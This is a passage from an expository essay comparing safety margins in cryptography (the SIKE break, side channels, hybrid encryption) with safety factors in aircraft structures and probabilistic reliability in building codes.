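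Hash functions are another example. Some of them use a cipher as a component and feed the message into it in place of the key, so an attacker who chooses the messages can create any relation between keys he likes. The attack seems irrelevant to anyone who encrypts data under random keys, but it is a good reason not to use AES-256 as a ready-made component for a hash function.

### SIKE

SIKE was a method for two people to agree on a secret key over a public channel, designed to resist quantum computers, which could break the methods in common use. It was built on SIDH, a protocol that David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011. NIST moved SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for quantum-resistant methods on 5 July 2022. Before the end of that month, Castryck and Decru broke it with an ordinary computer, using the attack in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*.

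SIKE has no rounds. Its security was supposed to depend on the size of a prime number *p*, and its designers offered four sizes. The protocol uses elliptic curves and maps between them called *isogenies*. These form a huge network in which each point is a curve and each link is an isogeny. Alice and Bob start at the same curve and each takes a secret walk. In the smallest version, Alice takes 216 steps along one type of link and Bob takes 137 along another. They announce the curves where they ended up. Each then starts from the other's curve and follows directions equivalent to their own walk. Both arrive at the same place, which gives them their shared key.

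To make the second walk possible, Alice and Bob must also publish where their secret walks send certain agreed points on the starting curve. Castryck and Decru used this information to test guesses about Bob's walk, one small piece at a time. For each guess, they combine two curves into a two-dimensional object and use the published points to walk through a network of such objects. If the guess is right, the last object splits back into two curves, which has only about a 10/*p* chance of happening, practically zero, when the guess is wrong.

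Bob has about three choices at each of 137 steps. An attacker who had to guess all the steps together would face 3¹³⁷, or about 2²¹⁷, possibilities, but one who can check each step separately needs only a few hundred tests. The best earlier general attack was much faster than trying every possibility, but it still took about the fourth root of *p* operations, or 2¹⁰⁸ for the smallest version.

Castryck and Decru ran their program on a single processor core. By the time they presented the attack at a conference (Castryck and Decru, 2023), they had made it several times faster.

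| Version | Length of *p* | NIST security level | Time in 2022 | Time in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 434 bits | 1 | 62 minutes | 10 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 503 bits | 2 | 2 hours 19 minutes | 20 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 610 bits | 3 | 8 hours 15 minutes | 55 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 751 bits | 5 | 20 hours 37 minutes | 3 hours 15 minutes |

The table also shows why a larger prime would not have protected SIKE. Going from the smallest version to the largest multiplies the work of the old attack by about 2⁷⁹, but that of the new one by only about 20. If the same trend continued, the new attack on a prime ten times as long as the smallest would take one processor core roughly five years, a trivial amount of computing for a government or a large company. Alice and Bob would also have to do far more work, and SIKE would lose its main attraction, its short keys.

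This is a crude extrapolation from four sizes, but theory supports it. Castryck and Decru gave heuristic arguments that the attack runs in *polynomial time*, meaning the work grows like a fixed power of the length of *p* instead of multiplying with every few bits added. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, a follow-up, proves this for a faster version of the attack, assuming a famous unproved conjecture and some knowledge about the starting curve. Without that knowledge, the follow-up's attack is slower, but the work still grows less than exponentially.

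The attack relies on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, 14 years before SIDH, but nobody had seen that it could be used to break the protocol. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, remarks that the extra points, which the attack exploits, "have always been a concern". Other researchers had used them to attack versions in which Alice's and Bob's walks had very different lengths. In 2019, Chloe Martindale and Lorenz Panny presented their unsuccessful attempts to break SIDH at a conference for failed approaches. Three years later, Martindale was close to the same attack when Castryck and Decru published it.

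This complicates the idea that failed attacks are evidence of strength. Capable people had tried to break SIDH for eleven years, and had even studied the part of it that the successful attack used. Their failures were some evidence that the known methods wouldn't work, but little evidence against an attack based on a theorem they hadn't thought to apply. Aumasson may be right that ciphers such as AES are less exposed to such surprises. A cipher's designers can use whatever operations scramble data well, but a scheme like SIKE needs mathematical structure so that Alice and Bob can reach the same key. An attacker may be able to use that structure too.

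The attack needs the extra points and the known lengths of the walks. Castryck and Decru state that it doesn't apply to other isogeny-based systems, such as CSIDH and SQIsign.

### Side channels

In a *side-channel attack*, the attacker measures the time, electric power or some other physical trace of an encryption rather than looking for a mathematical weakness in the cipher. For example, AES begins by XORing each plaintext byte with a key byte, and many programs then look up the result in a table stored in memory. If the attacker knows the plaintext and can tell from the timing which part of the table the program read, he learns something about the key byte. He gets this information from the first round, so adding more rounds doesn't stop the attack. Programmers can prevent it by writing code whose timing and memory use don't depend on the key, or by using the AES instructions built into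 most modern processors.

### Preparing for unknown kinds of attack

Nobody can calculate how many rounds would stop an attack that nobody has described. Designers can still reduce the chance that one discovery breaks everything, or limit the damage if it does.

Designers can build variety into the cipher. MARS has several kinds of operation and two kinds of round, partly because its designers hoped that a new attack on one component would fail on another. Variety can also repair a flaw in an existing design. Aumasson mentions that SHA-1 fixed the hash function SHA-0 by changing its operations, without adding rounds.

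A complicated cipher is also harder for its defenders to study. NIST reported that MARS had drawn criticism for its complexity, which may have held back the analysis of its security. Rijndael's designers could prove their bound on trails partly because every round has the same simple structure. With different rounds, they would have had to examine many more cases and might have missed a weak one. A round constant avoids most of this problem because it removes the repetition that slide attacks need but leaves the structure of the round, and the proof, unchanged. Variety that designers add without such a specific purpose is harder to justify, because nobody can check whether it helps.

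Designers can also combine two complete algorithms. In the *hybrid encryption* used for the move to quantum-resistant methods, two computers agree on one secret with an established elliptic-curve method and a second secret with a newer, quantum-resistant method. They feed both secrets into a hash function to get the key they use. If the combination is sound, an attacker has to break both methods.

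In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web connections, always combined with an established elliptic-curve method. Anyone who recorded that traffic can now break the SIKE part in minutes, but still can't read the messages without also breaking the elliptic-curve part. If the connections had used SIKE alone, all the recorded messages would now be readable.

If the two methods in a hybrid each had one chance in twenty of failing, and the failures were independent, both would fail one time in 400. The risk is higher if the methods share a random number generator, a software library or the people who installed them, because one mistake could then defeat both. A large quantum computer would also break the elliptic-curve method, leaving only the newer one. A hybrid therefore mainly protects against a flaw in the newer method during the years before such a computer exists.

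Official advice differs on whether hybrids are worth the trouble. The German and French security agencies have recommended them for the transition to quantum-resistant methods. The American National Security Agency has said it is confident in the new standards and won't require hybrids for national security systems. One of its concerns is that a second algorithm makes software and protocols more complex. Since a hybrid takes little computing time on most devices, and SIKE failed so suddenly, the German and French position seems more persuasive for now. The American position will become stronger as the new methods survive more years of analysis.

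Finally, designers can prepare a replacement in case an algorithm fails. In 2025, NIST chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM, its main quantum-resistant standard for agreeing on keys. ML-KEM relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while HQC relies on error-correcting codes. A theorem that broke one would probably not break the other. A second version of ML-KEM with larger parameters would not give this protection. The attack that broke SIKEp434 also broke SIKEp751, which had larger parameters.

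A backup algorithm is useful only if systems can switch to it, so engineers try to write protocols that let two computers choose among several algorithms. But in 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could trick many web browsers and servers into choosing a deliberately weak form of encryption from the 1990s, which they still supported although almost nobody needed it. Operators therefore have to remove old algorithms as well as be able to add new ones quickly.

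## The 1.5 safety factor in aircraft structures

US law requires an airliner's structure to carry 1.5 times the largest load expected in service. This basic safety factor dates from the 1930s and is the same for every airliner, whereas cipher designers choose their own number of rounds. Engineers can also check it by bending a wing until it breaks, a kind of test that cryptographers don't have.

### From limit load to proof

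Engineers first work out the limit load under the rules in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010). For a wing, it usually comes from a manoeuvre or a gust. When a pilot pulls out of a dive, the wings have to lift more than the plane weighs. Engineers call the ratio of lift to weight the *load factor*, *n*, and the Code of Federal Regulations gives a formula for the value they must assume:

*n* = 2.1 + 24,000/(*W* + 10,000)

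Here *W* is the plane's maximum takeoff weight in pounds. The load factor can't be less than 2.5 and need not be more than 3.8. Above 50,000 pounds the formula gives less than 2.5, so every large airliner uses 2.5. The wings must also withstand a load factor of −1, as if the plane were flying upside down. Gusts add more cases, because an upward gust increases lift. Engineers design each part of the structure for whichever case loads it most.

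They then multiply the limit load by 1.5 to get the ultimate load. The structure must support the limit load "without detrimental permanent deformation", so a wing may bend but has to spring back, and the bending can't interfere with safe operation. It must support the ultimate load "without failure for at least 3 seconds", but may stay bent afterwards. European rules use the same factor of 1.5 and the same load factors, according to *QF 32 and the Airbus A380* (2012), a mailing-list discussion about system safety.

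Engineers also assume that the metal is weaker than average, because samples of the same alloy break at slightly different stresses. If the failure of one part could cause the whole structure to fail, they typically use the *A-basis* strength, which at least 99 percent of the material should exceed. They may use the *B-basis* strength, which at least 90 percent should exceed, if neighbouring parts could take over the load.

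Finally, the manufacturer must prove that the structure meets both requirements. An airliner has too many critical loading conditions to test them all, and a test to ultimate load often leaves the specimen permanently bent. Manufacturers therefore rely mainly on calculations and use tests to check them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *Proof of Structure* (2014) treats computer models of complex structures as reliable only if full-scale tests have validated them. A new kind of structure normally needs tests to both limit and ultimate load, but earlier tests may be enough for a slightly modified one.

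A manufacturer that relies on a test alone might test a specimen made of unusually strong metal. For metal parts with no second path for the load, the FAA suggests raising the test loads by another 15 percent, so the part has to hold 1.725 times the limit load.

### A worked example

Suppose an airliner weighs 200 tonnes at takeoff. In level flight, its wings lift 200 tonnes. With a load factor of 2.5, they must lift 500 tonnes without lasting damage, and the ultimate load is 1.5 times that, or 750 tonnes.

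Engineers might calculate that a strip of aluminium in the wing's lower skin, which stretches as the wing bends upwards, carries 200 kilonewtons (kN) at limit load and therefore 300 kN at ultimate load. The strip has a cross-section of 750 square millimetres. Its alloy *yields*, meaning it begins to stretch permanently, at 320 newtons per square millimetre, and breaks at 440.

| Requirement | Load on the strip | Load it can carry | Margin of safety |
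|---|---|---|---|
| No yielding at limit load | 200 kN | 240 kN | 240/200 − 1 = 0.20 |
| No breaking at ultimate load | 300 kN | 330 kN | 330/300 − 1 = 0.10 |

The smaller margin determines how much metal the engineers could remove. They could reduce the cross-section to about 682 square millimetres, which would make the strip 9 percent lighter. Its margin against breaking would then be zero, but it would still meet the rule.

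This alloy breaks at about 1.4 times the stress at which it yields. If it broke at 1.7 times that stress, a strip just thick enough not to yield at limit load would hold 1.7 times that load before breaking. The requirement not to yield would then determine the strip's thickness, and the factor of 1.5 would have no effect. This connection between the factor and the properties of metals has led to a common mistake about where 1.5 came from.

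### Where 1.5 came from

In 1900, Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his flying machine to sustain about five times his own weight. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history written for the US Air Force, quotes the letter at the start. The history relies mainly on the accounts of two engineers who helped write the rules, A. Epstein of the Army Air Corps and F. R. Shanley of the civil aviation authority.

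In the 1920s, American designers specified only the load factor a plane had to reach before it broke. They assumed that this was about twice the load factor it would meet in flight, but they were thinking of typical manoeuvres, and no rule limited pilots to those. In 1924, James Doolittle reached a load factor of 7.8 in a fighter designed for 8.5, which left a safety factor of only 1.09. The Air Corps later raised the design load factor for fighters to 12.

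Around 1930, engineers measured the loads on one of these fighters, the PW-9, in violent manoeuvres. The tail loads reached about two thirds of the design value. One report assumed that planes needed a factor of 2 and concluded that the design loads should go up. A second report used the same measurements to support a factor of 1.5. Muller and Schmid point out that the data couldn't justify either number statistically. The highest load factor in the tests was 9, which would have given a safety factor of 12/9, or 1.33.

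The PW-9 could thus have a safety factor of 2, 1.5 or 1.33, depending on which load engineers divided by. Part of the drop from 2 to 1.5 was a change in what engineers meant by the expected load, and the planes didn't become weaker. The safety factor of AES-128 similarly depends on which attacks one counts.

The factor of 1.5 seems to have been chosen from experience. Epstein recalled that planes were flying at two thirds or more of their design loads without damage to their structures. Shanley preferred 1.5 because it kept the permitted loads high. A fighter designed for a load factor of 12 could fly at load factors up to 8 with a safety factor of 1.5, but only up to 6 with a safety factor of 2. The Air Corps adopted 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and for the whole structure in March 1934, and it was added to the civil rules the same year.

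Engineers were also learning how to set the limit load, the largest load they expected a plane to meet. They drew a diagram of the speeds and accelerations that a pilot was allowed to combine, and designed the plane for that range. They left out the highest load factors on record, because fighters designed for those would have needed an ultimate load factor of 15.75 and been too heavy. The limit load was therefore already a compromise before they multiplied it by 1.5.

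Muller and Schmid conclude that the aluminium alloy 24ST supported the choice of 1.5 but didn't cause it. Some writers attribute the factor to 24ST because the alloy came into use at about the same time and broke at roughly 1.5 times the stress at which it yielded. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, three NASA engineers, call this a misconception in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*. The Air Corps had chosen 1.5 for tail loads before it began using 24ST. The earlier alloy, 17ST, had a ratio of 1.72, and a common aircraft steel had one of about 1.3. Shanley also objected that many parts buckle or fail at their joints, and in those cases the ratio is of little use to engineers.

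In 1939 the same misconception led the head of the Air Corps structures branch to seriously consider lowering the factor, because newer alloys yielded closer to their breaking stress. He took no action after hearing that the factor covered uncertainties such as fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variations in metal thickness.

Epstein later described the origin of 1.5 as an opinion about what was representative of service flying. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, agree that nobody could substantiate it statistically at the time. Engineers seem to have inherited the number rather than derived it. Daemen and Rijmen could argue for four extra rounds from the way their cipher worked, whereas the Air Corps had mostly a record of planes that hadn't broken, and those planes hadn't been exposed to every condition they could face.

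### Spacecraft, missiles and untested structures

NASA's factor of 1.4 comes from a study of one rocket. In the X-20 programme, the Air Force wanted to launch a small spaceplane on a large booster, and its engineers looked for ways to save weight. According to Zipay and colleagues, they chose a factor of 1.4 against breaking together with 1.1 against yielding, and intended the pair only for that booster. NASA's spaceflight programmes later accepted the 1.4 without the 1.1.

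NASA engineers compensated by updating the flight software on launch day to control the loads during ascent, restricting how spacecraft could fly during re-entry, and using measurements from flights to correct their models. In the 1990s, a working group from all the NASA centres made 1.4 the agency-wide minimum for metal structures, again by consensus. Engineers from the crewed and robotic programmes agreed on it because they thought a lower factor would save too little weight to justify the added risk.

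| Structure | Factor against breaking |
|---|---|
| Airliners and transport helicopters | 1.5 |
| NASA spacecraft, metal structures | 1.4 |
| US military missiles, 1959 specification | 1.25 |
| Untested metal parts of the Hubble Space Telescope | 2.0 |
| Untested structures, recommended by NASA's Goddard center | 2.6 |
| Untested launch shroud of the Skylab space station | 3.0 |

In the last three rows, engineers working without a test used safety factors of about 2 to 3 instead of the usual 1.4, which suggests how much extra margin a test can replace.

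Zipay and colleagues nevertheless object to using a factor of 2 as a substitute for testing. Early in the Space Shuttle programme, engineers accepted it for modifications to Air Force payloads that had already passed tests to ultimate load. Engineers later used it for structures that nobody had tested. Extra metal is little help if the engineers have misunderstood which parts carry the load, or if the material is brittle.

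### What the factor covers

Zipay and colleagues list three things that the factor is meant to cover:

- loads in service that accidentally exceed the limit load
- bending beyond what the structure reaches at limit load, which could endanger it
- parts that are thinner than the engineers assumed but still within the manufacturing tolerance

The last of these can use up a noticeable part of the factor. A spacecraft has tens of thousands of parts, and engineers don't calculate the strength of each one at its minimum thickness. Under the Shuttle's rules, they could assume a thickness of up to 1.10 times the minimum for a part that might break and 1.05 times for one that might buckle. If a part under tension is assumed to be 10 percent thicker than the minimum but is made at the minimum, its real factor is 1.4/1.1, or about 1.27.

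Zipay and colleagues also list what the factor isn't meant to cover: errors in the analysis, poor design, variation in material strength, and manufacturing mistakes such as misdrilled holes and missing parts. If the spare strength happens to save a structure from one of these, they call it "merely a serendipitous occurrence". They list these exclusions because they have often met experienced engineers who think the factor covers them.

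This list conflicts with other accounts, including the NASA white paper by Raju and colleagues, which excludes uncertainty about external loads from what the factor covers. Engineers in the 1930s gave the factor a broader purpose. The report that argued for 1.5 from the PW-9 tests described the extra 50 percent as an allowance for imperfect materials, approximate analysis and poor knowledge of the loads.

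Zipay and colleagues argue that no part of the factor can be meant to cover errors in computer models, because the factor is older than the computers. This isn't convincing as history, because the engineers who chose 1.5 were worried about their own, cruder calculations.

The narrow list makes sense as advice to designers, though. If every specialist relies on the same spare strength to absorb his own errors, they will count it several times. Suppose the metal is 10 percent thinner and 10 percent weaker than assumed, the stress is 10 percent higher than calculated, and the plane meets a load 10 percent above the limit. Together, these small problems reduce the factor from 1.5 to 1.00.

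### Flight beyond the limit load

The extra 50 percent of strength is for overloads that happen despite the operating limits, and a pilot may not use it to fly harder. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Maneuvering flight load factors* (2024), a plane's operating limits can't exceed the limit load factors. Beyond those, the structure may bend permanently, and it has to survive the ultimate load for only three seconds. The Air Corps already required crews to inspect a plane if they suspected an overload had deformed it, and to repair it if necessary.

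Such overloads are rare, but Zipay and colleagues describe several. In 1966, a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in a gust far stronger than its designers had allowed for. In 1979, a TWA Boeing 727 rolled over twice and fell 34,000 feet in about a minute. The crew landed the badly damaged plane, and all 89 people on board survived.

In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 went into a dive over the Pacific, and the people on board experienced up to 5 g, or five times their normal weight. The plane held together, although an airliner of that size needs an ultimate load factor of only 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75. The rule sets a minimum for a heavily loaded plane, and this one, near the end of a long flight, had burned much of its fuel. Its parts may also have been stronger than the rule required. A plane can therefore survive more than its ultimate load factor, but its designers don't guarantee this.

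### The A380 wing test

In February 2006, Airbus tested the wings of its new A380 in France. The structure had already carried the limit load, but one wing broke as engineers increased the load towards 1.5 times that level. HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* reports that Alain Garcia, Airbus's head of engineering, put the break at between 1.45 and 1.5 times the limit load. AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* gives 145 percent, or 3.3 percent short of the target. The wing had bent more than 24 feet when it broke between its two engines.

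Airbus expected to need only small changes. Flight International quoted Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company EADS, as telling reporters that "the static test of the wing will not be redone". European and American regulators certified the A380 that December.

A post on a pilots' forum by PBL (2007) explains how Airbus satisfied the authorities without breaking another wing. Airbus compared the test results with its calculations to measure the error in the calculations, and redesigned the place that had failed. It then calculated that the new wing's strength would exceed 1.5 times the limit load by at least that error. The authorities accepted this as equivalent to a test. A forum post is weak evidence for what a regulator decided, but the account is consistent with the FAA's later guidance. Under that guidance, whether an early failure requires another test depends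 on how well the manufacturer understands the failure and whether the test can validate the analysis.

This approach seems reasonable. Airbus learned from the broken wing where its calculations were wrong and by how much, and a second test would mainly have checked whether it had corrected them. A wing that fails at 145 percent of the limit load isn't much more dangerous than one that fails at 150, since both can carry far more than the limit load. A wing that held until 180 percent would have met the requirement, but every A380 would then have carried unnecessary metal on every flight. Designers who try to meet the requirement with little to spare can expect to miss it sometimes.

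An A380 flew at the Singapore air show within days of the test, and AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) assured visitors that they were safe. If that plane's wings had the same weakness, its safety factor was compensating for an error in the analysis, and Zipay and colleagues say the factor isn't meant to do that.

The wing test covered only one specimen under one pattern of load. It couldn't show how the wing would respond to decades of smaller loads, which the rules treat separately.

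### Weight, testing and inspection

Aircraft designers keep the factor low because a plane has to lift its own structure. Zipay and colleagues use a rule of thumb in which structural weight grows as the safety factor raised to the power 0.604. The rule comes from aluminium planes built between 1930 and 1950, so it is only a rough guide for modern ones.

Suppose our 200-tonne airliner has 50 tonnes of structure. If the rules required a factor of 2 instead of 1.5, the formula gives

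50 × (2/1.5)^0.604 ≈ 59.5 tonnes

The extra 9.5 tonnes are about the weight of 95 passengers with their luggage. The plane would also need more fuel or have to carry fewer passengers.

The same formula shows that lowering the factor to 1.4 would make the structure only 4 percent lighter, and lowering it to 1.25 would make it about 10 percent lighter. Zipay and colleagues think engineers have better ways to save weight, such as tighter manufacturing tolerances, stronger batches of metal and operating rules that reduce the loads. They also want engineers to stop adding arbitrary "uncertainty factors" on top of the official one. Removing weight later cost about $10,000 per pound on Apollo and $50,000 on the Shuttle.

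A factor as low as 1.5 is workable partly because aircraft have other protections. Engineers use tests to correct their calculations before passengers fly, and operating limits keep most flights below the limit load. Cipher designers can't set comparable limits on attackers.

Inspection can also find damage while the structure still has strength to spare. On the Space Shuttle's first flight, a pressure wave from the booster ignition shook the orbiter at a frequency engineers hadn't expected. Inspectors later found a buckled strut near the nose. NASA replaced it and used water to dampen the wave on later launches.

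Engineers expected that nobody could inspect or repair the structure of the International Space Station during more than 15 years in orbit, so they made more cautious assumptions about the thickness of its parts. Pressure vessels, parts that might buckle and parts with no backup had to be strong enough at the minimum thickness on the drawing.

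## Turning a safety factor into a probability of failure

The engineers who chose a factor of 1.5 for aircraft couldn't say how often a structure built to it would break. A safety factor compares strength with load, but to turn it into a probability of failure, engineers also need to know how much each varies around its average.

### Three beams

Suppose beams of a certain design have an average strength of 150 units, and the heaviest load placed on each one in its lifetime averages 100. Both strength and load vary from beam to beam, and engineers measure this variation by the standard deviation. If the values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95 percent within two.

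A beam fails if its strength *R* is less than its load *S*, so its safety depends on the gap *R* − *S*. If *R* and *S* are independent and both follow normal distributions, the gap does too. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the two variances. The *reliability index*, written β, is the number of standard deviations between the mean gap and zero:

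β = (mean *R* − mean *S*) / √(var *R* + var *S*)

The probability of failure is Φ(−β), the share of a bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean.

If strength and load each have a standard deviation of 10, the gap has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(100 + 100), or about 14.1. This gives a β of 50/14.1, or 3.54, and a probability of failure of about 2 in 10,000. The table compares this beam, A, with two others, all with an average load of 100.

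| Beam | Average strength | Standard deviation of strength | Standard deviation of load | β | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 10 | 10 | 3.54 | 2 in 10,000 |
| B | 150 | 15 | 20 | 2.00 | 2 in 100 |
| C | 200 | 20 | 20 | 3.54 | 2 in 10,000 |

Beams A and B both have a safety factor of 1.5, but B is about a hundred times as likely to fail. Beam C needs a factor of 2 to be as safe as A, because its strength and load vary twice as much as A's. Someone who knew only the safety factors would think C was the safest and A and B were equally safe.

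According to *Load and resistance factor design*, a paper on steel structures, β typically ranges from 2 to 6, and each additional unit lowers the probability of failure very roughly tenfold.

In practice, engineers usually start from a cautious value for strength, such as one that only 5 percent of beams fall below, instead of dividing average strength by average load. If they also use a load so high that only 5 percent of beams will carry more, the safety factor is 1.15 for beam A, 0.94 for B and 1.26 for C. These cautious values show that beam B is dangerous, but they still make C look safer than A.

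### Separate factors for loads and strengths

Most modern building codes use several *partial factors* instead of one safety factor. Engineers multiply each kind of load by its own factor and divide the strength of each material by another. They can then use larger factors for the loads and materials that vary most, without calculating a probability of failure for every beam.

*Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) gives a simple way to derive the factors from a target value of β. Suppose code writers want every beam to be as safe as beam C. They first find the most likely combination of load and strength at which beam C fails. Here both are 150, each 2.5 standard deviations from its average. The load factor is 150 divided by the average load of 100, or 1.5. The strength factor is 167, the strength that only 5 percent of these beams fall below, divided by 150, or about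 1.11.

An engineer can now check a beam by dividing its cautious strength by 1.11 and multiplying its load by 1.5. Beam B's strength falls from 125 to about 113 and the load rises to 150, so the beam fails the check, as it should. But beam A also fails, with a reduced strength of about 120, even though it is as safe as beam C. The load factor of 1.5 assumes a load that varies twice as much as beam A's. Partial factors are reliable only for structures similar to those they were designed for.

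The Space Shuttle's engineers used a similar idea to make its external fuel tank lighter. Larsen and Raju's *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach* explains that the engineers applied a factor of 1.25 to loads they could predict well, such as steady thrust, and the usual 1.4 to the rest. If predictable loads made up three quarters of the total, the combined factor was 0.75 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 1.4, or about 1.29. The lower factor helped them remove 6,000 pounds from the tank.

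Under the Eurocodes, the European standards for buildings and bridges, engineers multiply permanent loads, mainly the structure's own weight, by 1.35 and variable loads, such as snow, wind and people, by 1.50. They divide the strength of concrete by 1.5 and the strength of the steel bars inside it by 1.15. If a floor beam carries 60 units of permanent load and 40 units of people and furniture, its strength after this division must be at least 1.35 × 60 + 1.50 × 40, or 141 units.

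These factors are meant to achieve a β of about 3.8 over 50 years, which corresponds to a probability of failure of about 7 in 100,000. Vrouwenvelder gives targets of 4.3 (about 1 in 100,000) for structures whose failure would have serious consequences and 3.3 (about 5 in 10,000) for those whose failure would matter less. He points out that the targets don't depend on how much extra safety would cost, although in theory they should.

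### Calibration to older designs

Code writers mostly chose their targets by *calibration*. They calculated β for designs that followed the old rules, then set the new factors to give similar values. In the United States, Galambos, Ellingwood and colleagues (1982), in *Probability Based Load Criteria*, assessed the design practice of the time before new load factors replaced it. Larsen and Raju note that calibration assumes the existing practice was safe and economical. For American steel structures, calibration led to a β of 3.0 for members such as beams and 4.5 for the connections between them.

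The older rules had changed through trial and error. *On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024) describes how British engineers used a safety factor of 2.0 for reinforcing steel in the early twentieth century. In 1939, with steel in short supply, the British Standards Institution lowered it to 1.8 for parts pulled lengthwise and 1.6 for parts that bend. After the war, engineers judged the lower factors reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both, so it was the shortage, rather than any calculation, that led them to use less steel.

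Calibration gives code writers a defensible starting point, but they still have to decide which old designs to copy. Ditlevsen, in *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design*, called calibration the only practicable and politically reasonable way to choose a target at present, but found that β varied considerably among structures designed to the same code. If some old buildings have a β of 3 and others a β of 4, and all have stood, code writers can't tell from the record which value is right, because the safer buildings may be wasteful or the others may have been lucky.

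The same problem affects the Eurocodes. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated β for 810 design cases with different materials, loads and ways of failing. The average was 3.74, 3.51 or 3.48, depending on which of three permitted rules a country uses to combine loads. Under the rule with the highest average, β ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. If these values are taken literally, the weakest designs are more than 2,000 times as likely to fail as the strongest, although all satisfy the same code.

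Much of this spread arises because the Eurocodes use the same factor of 1.50 for every variable load, although some loads are harder to predict than others. Köhler and colleagues worked out which factors would bring every case as close as possible to the target:

| Load | Current factor | Recalibrated factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| People, furniture and other imposed loads | 1.50 | 1.60 |
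| Wind | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| Snow | 1.50 | 2.35 |

The new factors would cut the standard deviation of β from 0.46 to 0.24. The floor beam from the earlier example would need a strength of about 135 instead of 141. A roof beam with 60 units of permanent load and 40 of snow would need about 165, 17 percent more than it needs now.

The committee did not adopt these factors. In *The Second Generation Eurocodes*, Formichi (2025), who chairs the committee responsible for the basic rules, gives three reasons for caution: the theoretical basis was open to question, the new factors could have far-reaching economic consequences, and the record of existing structures showed no urgent need for change. Köhler and colleagues likewise know of no evidence that failures have increased in about 20 years of using the Eurocodes.

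This decision seems reasonable, but it shows that the committee trusted the roofs more than the calculation. According to the calculation, roofs under snow were much less safe than the code intended. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes the targets and factors as still under debate.

### Loads that nobody has measured

The calculated probabilities are hard to trust partly because they depend on extreme loads and strengths, which have rarely or never been measured. The calculation for beam C used a bell curve for the loads. Engineers often prefer other curves that have the same average and standard deviation but make very high loads more likely. Two common ones are the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the load follows a bell curve, and the Gumbel, which describes the largest of many loads, such as a year's strongest wind.

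The next table shows what happens to beam C if only the shape of the load curve changes. The load's average stays at 100 and its standard deviation at 20.

| Load curve | Load exceeded 1 time in 20 | Load exceeded 1 time in 10,000 | Probability that beam C fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 133 | 174 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Lognormal | 136 | 205 | 9 in 10,000 |
| Gumbel | 137 | 235 | 21 in 10,000 |

The curves give almost the same value for the load that one beam in twenty will meet, but their values for the load that one in ten thousand will meet differ by more than a third. An engineer with 50 measurements would expect two or three above the 1-in-20 level and almost certainly none near the 1-in-10,000 level. Her choice of curve could still change the probability of failure tenfold. Hansson calls this problem *distribution arbitrariness* and considers it a major reason why engineers use safety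 factors even for dangers they would in theory prefer to describe by probabilities.

The shape of the curves can also change which of two structures looks safer. The American calibration for steel that Larsen and Raju describe used a formula based on logarithms:

β = ln(mean *R* / mean *S*) / √(*V*ᴿ² + *V*ˢ²)

Each *V* is a standard deviation divided by its mean. Beams A and C have the same β by the earlier formula, but this one gives 3.37 for A and 3.10 for C. Ditlevsen made the same point about whole codes, that structures equally reliable by one code's calculation method aren't equally reliable by another's, even if both methods are about equally justifiable.

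In principle, engineers could check a calculated probability of failure by counting collapses. If more than 40,000 similar structures stood for 50 years without a failure, engineers could be 95 percent confident that the probability was below the Eurocodes' 7 in 100,000. Europe has enough buildings for this, but they aren't all similar. Some would also collapse because of gross errors, which the Eurocodes make no allowance for, so the observed rate would not measure the same thing as the calculated one.

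For these reasons, β is more useful for comparing designs under the same assumptions than for predicting how many structures will fail. Vrouwenvelder accepts that engineers rarely have enough data to treat the probabilities as frequencies. He treats them as degrees of belief, which engineers can revise when they learn something new from an inspection or a test.

### Dangers without a meaningful probability

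Some philosophers of engineering think safety factors would still be needed even with better data. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. They consider probability calculations particularly good for setting priorities and for estimating how much a safety measure would help. But they argue that most applications involve too much uncertainty for a calculation to give an objective probability of failure, and that engineers need safety factors for dangers that have no meaningful probability at all.

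Hansson gave examples of such dangers in his earlier article. Nobody can predict how likely a new material is to fail in an unexpected way, or how people will react to a new design. For instance, drivers with better brakes are known to drive faster or brake later.

Hansson also imagined a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so small that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should install the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

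The conclusion seems right, but one can also reach it with probabilities. Suppose the shipbuilder calculates a one in a billion chance of sinking. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his calculation is badly wrong, and in that case the ship has a 1 in 100 chance of sinking, the real chance of sinking is at least 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times his figure, so lifeboats may be worth their cost. The numbers are guesses, but they make the reason for the lifeboats explicit.

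Lifeboats are also a separate barrier rather than a larger safety factor. They help even if the hull fails for a reason nobody thought of. A hull twice as thick might fail for that same reason, so the example supports adding backups more than it supports adding strength.

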